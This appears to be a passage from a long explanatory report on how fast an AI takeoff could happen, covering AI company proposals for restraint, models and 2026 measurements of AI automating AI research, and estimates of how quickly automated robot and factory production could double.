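Participants would say how strange the scenario seemed and whether they would want the government to prevent it. With 2,400 participants, each comparison would be between two groups of 1,200, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Suppose 70% wanted to prevent the one-week transition and 62% the fifty-year one, while 85% wanted to prevent rule by AI and 47% the version with elected governments. The destination would then matter far more than the speed, with a difference of 38 points compared with 8.

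It is hard to keep the outcome the same, because someone who reads about a one-week transition will probably assume that millions of people lose their incomes with no time to retrain, even if the description doesn't say so. Their reaction to the speed would then include a reaction to mass poverty. The researchers could reduce this problem by telling half of the participants that everyone keeps their income throughout. If the one-week version still bothered these participants much more than the fifty-year version, they would dislike speed itself. If most of the difference disappeared, people would mainly have disliked the effects they expected speed to have.

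The researchers would also have to account for disbelief, which may have weakened the effect of the nearer dates in Menon and Zhang's study. They could ask participants to suppose that the scenario is true, and ask separately how likely they think it is. Otherwise, a calm reaction to a takeoff next year could mean either that people don't mind it or that they don't believe it will happen.

### What AI companies asked for in late 2026

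The leaders of AI companies have stated their objections in more detail than poll respondents can. On 30 November 2026, two months after the GovAI paper on an intelligence explosion, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for restraint. If a company would accept the same AI arriving more slowly, it objects to the speed rather than to the AI itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow AI development enough to get through the most dangerous period, but he rejects stopping or pausing it as both infeasible and undesirable. He believes that developers can build AI safely, that it will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the essay as the sequel to one from September in which Amodei called for a slowdown.

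Amodei proposes laws based on five principles. Three concern checks on AI companies: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside each company. The other two concern speed. One would pace the most advanced AI in general, and the other would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which the feedback loop behind most hard-takeoff scenarios runs without human involvement.

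Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

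A fixed wait like this affects fast development much more than slow development. If a new model takes about 90 days to train, adding 14 days makes each round about 16% longer. If AI could ever produce its successor in a single day, the same wait would make each round fifteen times as long. A rule that slows Anthropic only slightly today could therefore slow a hard takeoff considerably, if every leading company followed it.

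Some critics share Amodei's concern about speed but want a far longer delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because it doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. The US doesn't lead China by that many years, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

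Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a company that slows down but keeps the same practices will still end up with a dangerous AI.

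OpenAI's proposal is mainly about AI's eventual capabilities rather than how fast it develops. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument would apply equally to an AI that was developed slowly.

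Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company didn't.

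Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be fair if the limits were certain to keep rising. For example, if AI could be at most 10 points ahead of people on some scale, and regulators raised that limit by 2 points a year, AI could be 110 points ahead after fifty years. Once AI reached the limit, its lead could grow by only 2 points a year, so the proposal would limit only how fast AI pulls ahead. To limit how far ahead it gets, regulators would have to be willing to leave the limit where it is when safeguards fail to improve.

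Amodei's speed limits have a similar gap, because an AI that improves slowly can eventually reach any physically possible level of capability. People who object to superintelligence itself would need a permanent limit, which neither company proposes. Altman and Brockman do say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, so they at least allow for stopping.

News coverage has tended to treat both kinds of objection as complaints about speed. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) described capping how smart models can get as part of the debate over whether to slow AI down. According to Landymore's headline, Altman worries that AI is "progressing too fast", but the statements quoted in the article are about how smart AI should become. Poll respondents may also say "too fast" when they mean that AI is going too far.

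## How fast AI can improve AI

Most hard-takeoff scenarios begin with AI improving AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this feedback loop would either die out or explode, but he gave no figures for its strength. Researchers have since built mathematical models of it, and in 2026 they began to measure it inside an AI company.

### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. They assume the amount of computer hardware stays fixed, so all progress has to come from better software. Software here means everything apart from the chips, including training methods, model designs and data.

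Better software speeds up research by letting the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson describe the balance between these effects with *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking.

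In their example, one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. The pace after that depends on how much harder the next doubling is.

- If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs take three months to write the next six papers. Four AIs then take four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down, and *r* is about 0.6.
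- If each doubling needs twice as many papers, every doubling takes two months, and *r* is exactly 1.
- If each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third about five weeks. Progress speeds up, and *r* is about 1.7. Any number of doublings would fit into the first eight months.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a company whose first doubling takes one month.

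| Value of *r* | Length of the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 days | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 41 days | 4 years and 5 months |
| 1 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 2 | 22 days | 3 months and 10 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 2 months and 20 days |

In practice, *r* would fall as the software approached the best that a fixed set of chips can run, reaching zero at that limit. Early progress can still be fast when *r* is low. With an *r* of 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with how much the leading AI systems already improve in a year.

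### Estimating *r*

Nobody can measure *r* for fully automated research before it exists, so Eth and Davidson looked at human research and compared how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI had estimated an *r* of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

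Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out some important gains, such as entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Including these, they put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because human researchers had gained more computing power each year for testing their ideas. Each increase in scale may also have made new, easy improvements possible, which would not happen with fixed hardware.

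This range is too wide to settle much, since by the table's arithmetic a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at one end and just over three months at the other. Eth and Davidson considered an explosion at least decently likely, but said nobody could be confident either way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It concludes that the evidence for increasing returns is suggestive but highly uncertain, and that targeted experiments would be the best way to improve that evidence.

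In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a model of fully automated research many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and within four months in about 40%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20% of runs, and within four months in about 10%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the uncertain quantities, which involved a fair amount of guesswork.

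Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, but that estimate is for AI that still does only part of the research, so it does not contradict these results.

### Growth with and without an asymptote

In the third version of the research-paper example, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, so the curve on a graph approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at the eight-month mark. No one expects a real AI to become infinitely capable, but a process might follow such a curve for a while before something stopped it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord worked out what such a curve would require.

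The table compares three kinds of growth in an AI's ability, *A*, over *t* years. Each starts at 2.

| Kind of growth | *A* grows at a rate proportional to | Formula | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *A* | 2 × 2^*t* | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Faster than exponential, with no asymptote | *A* × log *A* | 2^(2^*t*) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
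| Towards a vertical asymptote | *A*² | 8 ÷ (4 − *t*) | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | Infinite |

Growth towards an asymptote is the slowest of the three for most of this period. It has only reached 16 after three and a half years, and nearly all of the growth comes in the last few weeks. So this kind of growth is not always the more dangerous kind in the time before the asymptote.

Economists usually assume that *A* grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula, and that it mostly disappears once the model includes the time each round of AI improving AI takes.

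A new AI can't help with research until it is built, so progress comes in steps. Suppose each generation takes three months and is a thousand times as capable as the last. After a year, four steps have made the AI a trillion times as capable as it was at the start. That gain is enormous but finite, and it would still be finite if each step were larger. An asymptote requires infinitely many steps in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

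The time each generation takes also has to shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, then a third, a quarter and so on. Ten generations then take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4 years. The total keeps growing without limit, so there is no asymptote. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into two years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter parts.

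The size of each improvement matters little. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, adding the same amount to *A* in every generation still produces an asymptote. The improvements can also get smaller, as long as their total has no upper limit.

Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985, long before Yudkowsky's similar story about engineers running on their own chips. In it, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches four years. Computing speed follows the third row of the table exactly.

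### What stops the generation time from shrinking

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times close to zero. An AI can already rewrite its scaffold, the program that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds. But a better scaffold can only help so much if the model inside it stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

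Training time is the most important limit on software progress. Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs would delay an intelligence explosion, but they expect the runs to get shorter. In their example, researchers make training thirty times as efficient. They use part of the gain to cut a two-month run to a third of its length, and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power.

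If researchers repeated this four times, the runs would last about 60 days, 20 days, 7 days, 2 days and 18 hours, or three months in total, not counting the research in between. The four gains would multiply efficiency by 810,000. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits, so if the low figure is right, a fifth gain of the same size would be impossible. This route takes months even though the training runs shrink rapidly, but by the end new models could appear daily.

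Experiments also take time and computing power. A million AI researchers with the same chips as before can't run a million times as many experiments. Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around this. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could catch mistakes before a run begins or stop it once the answer is clear. They could also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. These methods would help, but some improvements may work only at full scale, so researchers can't discover them on small models.

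Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion: one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that also needs AI to expand chip production. Expanding chip production is the slowest of these steps. If *r* were too low for software to accelerate by itself, the other loops might still add enough to make progress speed up. The acceleration would then have to wait for new chips or factories, and its speed would depend partly on robots and construction.

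If the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over and the generation time falls, then settles into much faster exponential growth once the generation time reaches its minimum. Eventually it levels off, which could happen well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because of the limits of the chips or of neural network design, or a shortage of training data.

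None of this makes an explosion safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### A philosophical objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume, and that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. He doubts this growth because good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in computer chess.

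Ideas do get harder to find, but an *r* of 1.7 already accounts for this, and progress still accelerates because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Computer chips show both effects. Sustaining their rate of improvement has taken more and more researchers, yet Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that computing costs have historically halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending.

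Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would be at most ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, it would be at most a hundred times as fast. The last few tasks that AI can't do could therefore determine whether a transition takes months or years.

The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks, because whether progress appears linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord points out that a steady rise in ratings could also be described as exponential growth in the odds of winning.

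Some measures of AI ability can reach infinity without a singularity. For example, if an AI becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes on them becomes infinite, but it may be no better at anything else.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a philosophical reply to such criticisms, defends both the strong claim and a weaker one, that AI progress becomes very rapid for a period once AI contributes to research but doesn't have to keep accelerating. The weaker claim avoids most of Thorstad's objections and, if true, would be nearly as worrying. The rapid period would also be enough for a hard takeoff if it lasted long enough to reach superintelligence.

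### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, Anthropic's AI, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

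AI "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% in February is striking, even though Claude was rating itself and may have been too generous. But the share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because AI also helped with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people still had to check its work.

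### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the speed more directly. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR accepts no payment for such work. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on models' test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

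The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

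When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the tests underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration is an illusion. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is a judgement, and METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The measurements also mainly cover tasks with clear answers. Anthropic said it had removed much of the key evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

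Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

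Measurements like these are better evidence than employees' impressions. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey about the use of AI, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

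### Hours, months or years

Suppose going from automated research to superintelligence takes as much progress as going from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. Nobody knows the real distance, but assuming one lets us compare speeds. At 1.9 times the old pace, six years of progress takes a little over three years. At six times the old pace it takes one year, and at 24 times it takes three months. To finish within Vinge's 100 hours, research would have to be more than 500 times as fast.

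The evidence is strongly against a takeoff within hours. No speed-up measured so far is close to 500-fold, and a single training run for a leading model now takes far longer than 100 hours. Hours might be enough for one late step, after software improvements had already shortened training enormously, but not for the whole transition.

The transition could take months, but only if AI takes over nearly all the remaining research and *r* stays above 1 with little new hardware. The 2026 measurements don't show whether either will happen. At the measured pace, the transition would take years, but that pace is rising. Claude's share of leading roles grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from improving itself without people, but that the estimates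 could be wrong or progress could meet a bottleneck.

Ord is more sceptical. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, before METR's assessment, he said self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. In his paper, he also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a short run of data. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but it might not be heading for an asymptote. Near the borderline between fizzling out and exploding, small measurement errors can completely change the forecast.

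He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If the time between new models fell from three months to three weeks, and each model still improved as much as the last, that would be much stronger evidence for a transition lasting months than another rise in the share of tasks that AI leads would be.

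## How fast robots and factories could multiply

If AI research produced a superintelligence within a few months, the superintelligence would start with the machines the world already had. To change much outside its data centres, it would need far more robots, power stations and factories. The time it takes to build ordinary machines from steel and copper, using existing methods, gives a rough idea of how quickly it could get them without nanotechnology.

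### What has to copy itself

Production is self-replicating when a set of machines can together make all of their own parts from raw materials and energy, even if no single machine can copy itself. A robot arm, for example, contains motors, gears, wiring and chips. The motors need copper wire, so some machines have to mine ore, crush it, smelt it and draw the metal into wire. Others have to make steel, build factories, generate electricity and repair everything that wears out. Forethought imagines machines spread across many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

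The world's industry already copies itself in this way, but people do the work that machines can't. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how fast industry could copy itself if AI and robots took over that work.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has calculated what an automated American economy would produce if it were devoted entirely to growth. The table shows some of his results from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

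| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | Not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | Not listed | 0.5% |

Most of the effort of building more robots and factories goes into buildings, machinery and metal. Robots are a tiny part of it, so a company that learned to make them very quickly would have solved only a small part of the problem.

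### From AI-directed workers to automatic factories

Forethought expects growth to speed up before robots can replace people, because AI could direct human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice, while AI planned the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough figures:

- Workers could become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
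- Better management could triple output, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers could double as people move out of office jobs that AI has taken over.

The product is twelve, which they round to ten. They think this tenfold gain, a little over three doublings, could happen within a few years. It would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The figure for firms looks optimistic, since some of the best firms' advantage comes from better equipment, which AI can't provide just by giving advice.

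For growth to continue after that, robots have to replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and as much AI as the robots need, and they estimate the doubling time in two ways.

One method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could make the doubling two to four times faster. After allowing for building delays and labour costs, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

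The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched a highly productive person might do the work of six labourers, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots can't multiply that fast without new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then reduce it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight.

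They describe the work as a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods. They put the initial doubling time on the order of a year in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Ten doublings would take ten years at one a year, but thirty years at one every three years. Their first method covers only manufacturing, although factories can't multiply without mines, power stations and builders.

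### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder's calculation includes those other industries, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, then finds the mix of industries that grows fastest if it reinvests everything it makes. John von Neumann, whose remark to Ulam introduced the word "singularity", also worked out how to find this maximum growth rate.

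Suppose a single industry makes $1 worth of goods a year. It uses 40 cents' worth to make them and 10 cents' worth to replace worn-out machines, which leaves 50 cents' worth for expansion. If it needs 80 cents' worth of machinery for each $1 of yearly output, it can grow at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625 a year. Under continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or 1.1 years.

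With many industries, the same accounts have to balance for every product at once:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists what each industry produces. The tables *A*, *D* and *B* give the goods each industry uses up, the worn-out equipment it must replace, and the equipment it must own, all per dollar of output. Binder looks for the largest growth rate, *g*, that an economy can sustain. The table of his estimates shows how *g* falls as he adds more costs. He assumes that factories run around the clock, except during maintenance.

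| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

Hall also arrived at a one-year doubling, using a different method. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automated production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research, though they give no doubling time in their summary.

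Binder's result depends on AI that can do every job in these industries. It also applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay for a wider audience, estimates that total production would take several years to double during the changeover. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought his work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was.

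On the other hand, Binder assumes no new technology beyond what full automation requires. A superintelligence would presumably invent some.

### Ten doublings

Forethought assumes that robots get cheaper as factories make more of them. If a robot takes half as much work to build, the same factories can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved about once for every three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve once for every one to five doublings.

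Factories had roughly 4 million robots when Forethought made its estimate. Reaching 4 billion, or about one for every two people, would be a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 4 billion robots |
|---|---|
| 6 years, as in Forethought's figure for the latest doubling | 60 years |
| 1 year throughout | 10 years |
| 1 year, halving after every fifth doubling | 7 years and 6 months |
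| 1 year, halving after every second doubling | 3 years and 10 months |
| 1 year, halving after every doubling | 2 years |
| 10 hours throughout | 100 hours |

Learning makes an enormous difference, but even in the fastest of these versions the first doubling takes a year. A physical transformation within months would need a much shorter doubling time from the start.

The last row shows what it would take to finish within Vinge's 100 hours. Davidson and Hadshar used animals to gauge how fast complicated things can copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling every 29 hours. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks to double. To meet Vinge's deadline, robots and everything needed to make them would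 have to multiply almost three times as fast as fruit flies.

Epoch AI calls such comparisons weak evidence on their own, because nobody knows whether the analogy holds for machines. A fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot economy has to start with ore. We know from flies that a complicated object can copy itself within days, but not how to build a factory that does the same.

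Davidson and Hadshar also tried extending the learning curve until robots ran out of energy on Earth. They started with 100,000 humanoids and guessed that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion. By then the doubling time would be a few days under cautious assumptions, a few hours under moderate ones and less than a second under the most generous. No factory could turn ore into a robot in less than a second, so the curve can't hold that far. They settle on days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time, which they associate with the nanotechnology stage. They warn that if some other kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, it could slow the whole expansion.

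### Robots in 2026

Actual robots are multiplying much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that pace, the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, producing 4 billion would take almost 5,000 years.

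Most of these robots are also fixed machines built for a single task, such as assembly or sorting, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Binder thinks better AI would make ordinary hardware much more useful. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

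Humanoid robots are closer to general-purpose workers, and their numbers are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. At that rate, shipments double about every six months. According to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report on Counterpoint's research, manufacturers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter.

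The totals are uncertain. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), the head of a Chinese industry body says China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for the whole world.

Even the rapid growth is hard to interpret, because few of these robots replace workers, and demand for robot performers won't support many more doublings. IDC (2026), a market research company, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of the humanoids deployed in 2025. In Counterpoint's count for early 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%.

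MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, a robot working three times as many hours as a person would do the work of one and a half labourers, instead of the six in Forethought's calculation. It would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, before any allowance for new factories.

Hands may be the weak point in scaling up robot production. Each hand on the current version of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, has roughly 50 motorised parts, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). But robots may not need such complex hands. Denain and Rivière point out that better software has let robots with simple grippers do high-precision tasks. Binder adds that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch.

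### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots the world could be making by the end of 2030 if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. IDC's ordinary market forecast for 2030 is 510,000.

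The tightest constraint on building humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs between 20 and 40 of them. Factories worldwide make about 3 million reducers of one important type each year, and Denain and Rivière's design uses six of that type per robot, so present supply allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and production could grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

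Factory space is another constraint. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. At the same output per square foot, making 4 billion in a single year would take about 8,000 such plants.

The Second World War gives some idea of how fast production can grow when money hardly matters. At the accelerated wartime rate, American fighter production multiplied by 2.8 a year, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber production multiplied by 4.65 a year, doubling about every five and a half months. These rates apply to single products, though, and governments achieved them by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. An industrial explosion would have to expand nearly every heavy industry at once.

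Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are a guide to the first few years, and superintelligent managers might achieve faster growth. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected even the early growth to be slower. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots.

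### Waiting for factories, chips and power

The fastest large factories take about half a year to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, and trial production began about eight months after work started. Denain and Rivière say new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, while those in most Western countries take two years or more. American manufacturers can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

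A one-year doubling time is possible even if construction is slow, because builders can start many factories at once and begin the next group before finishing the last. But slow construction ties up materials that could otherwise be productive. In a factory that takes two years to build, the average part waits about a year before it is useful. Binder calculates that a wait of about a year for all buildings would lengthen the doubling time from 10.5 months to about 14. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates a separate delay for each industry and gets a similar overall growth rate.

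Construction times matter more at the start. A takeoff that lasted four months would end before even the most quickly built new factory had opened.

Chip production may be harder to speed up than construction. As Davidson and colleagues noted, a new chip factory takes years to build. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, though perhaps only after the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by building a bigger chip industry. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that he might have missed the problem because his data group chipmaking with a larger industry.

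His reply also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. He uses an estimate that one server could do the thinking of more than a hundred people, but the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If computing and robots both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth severely, but he expects those costs to keep falling.

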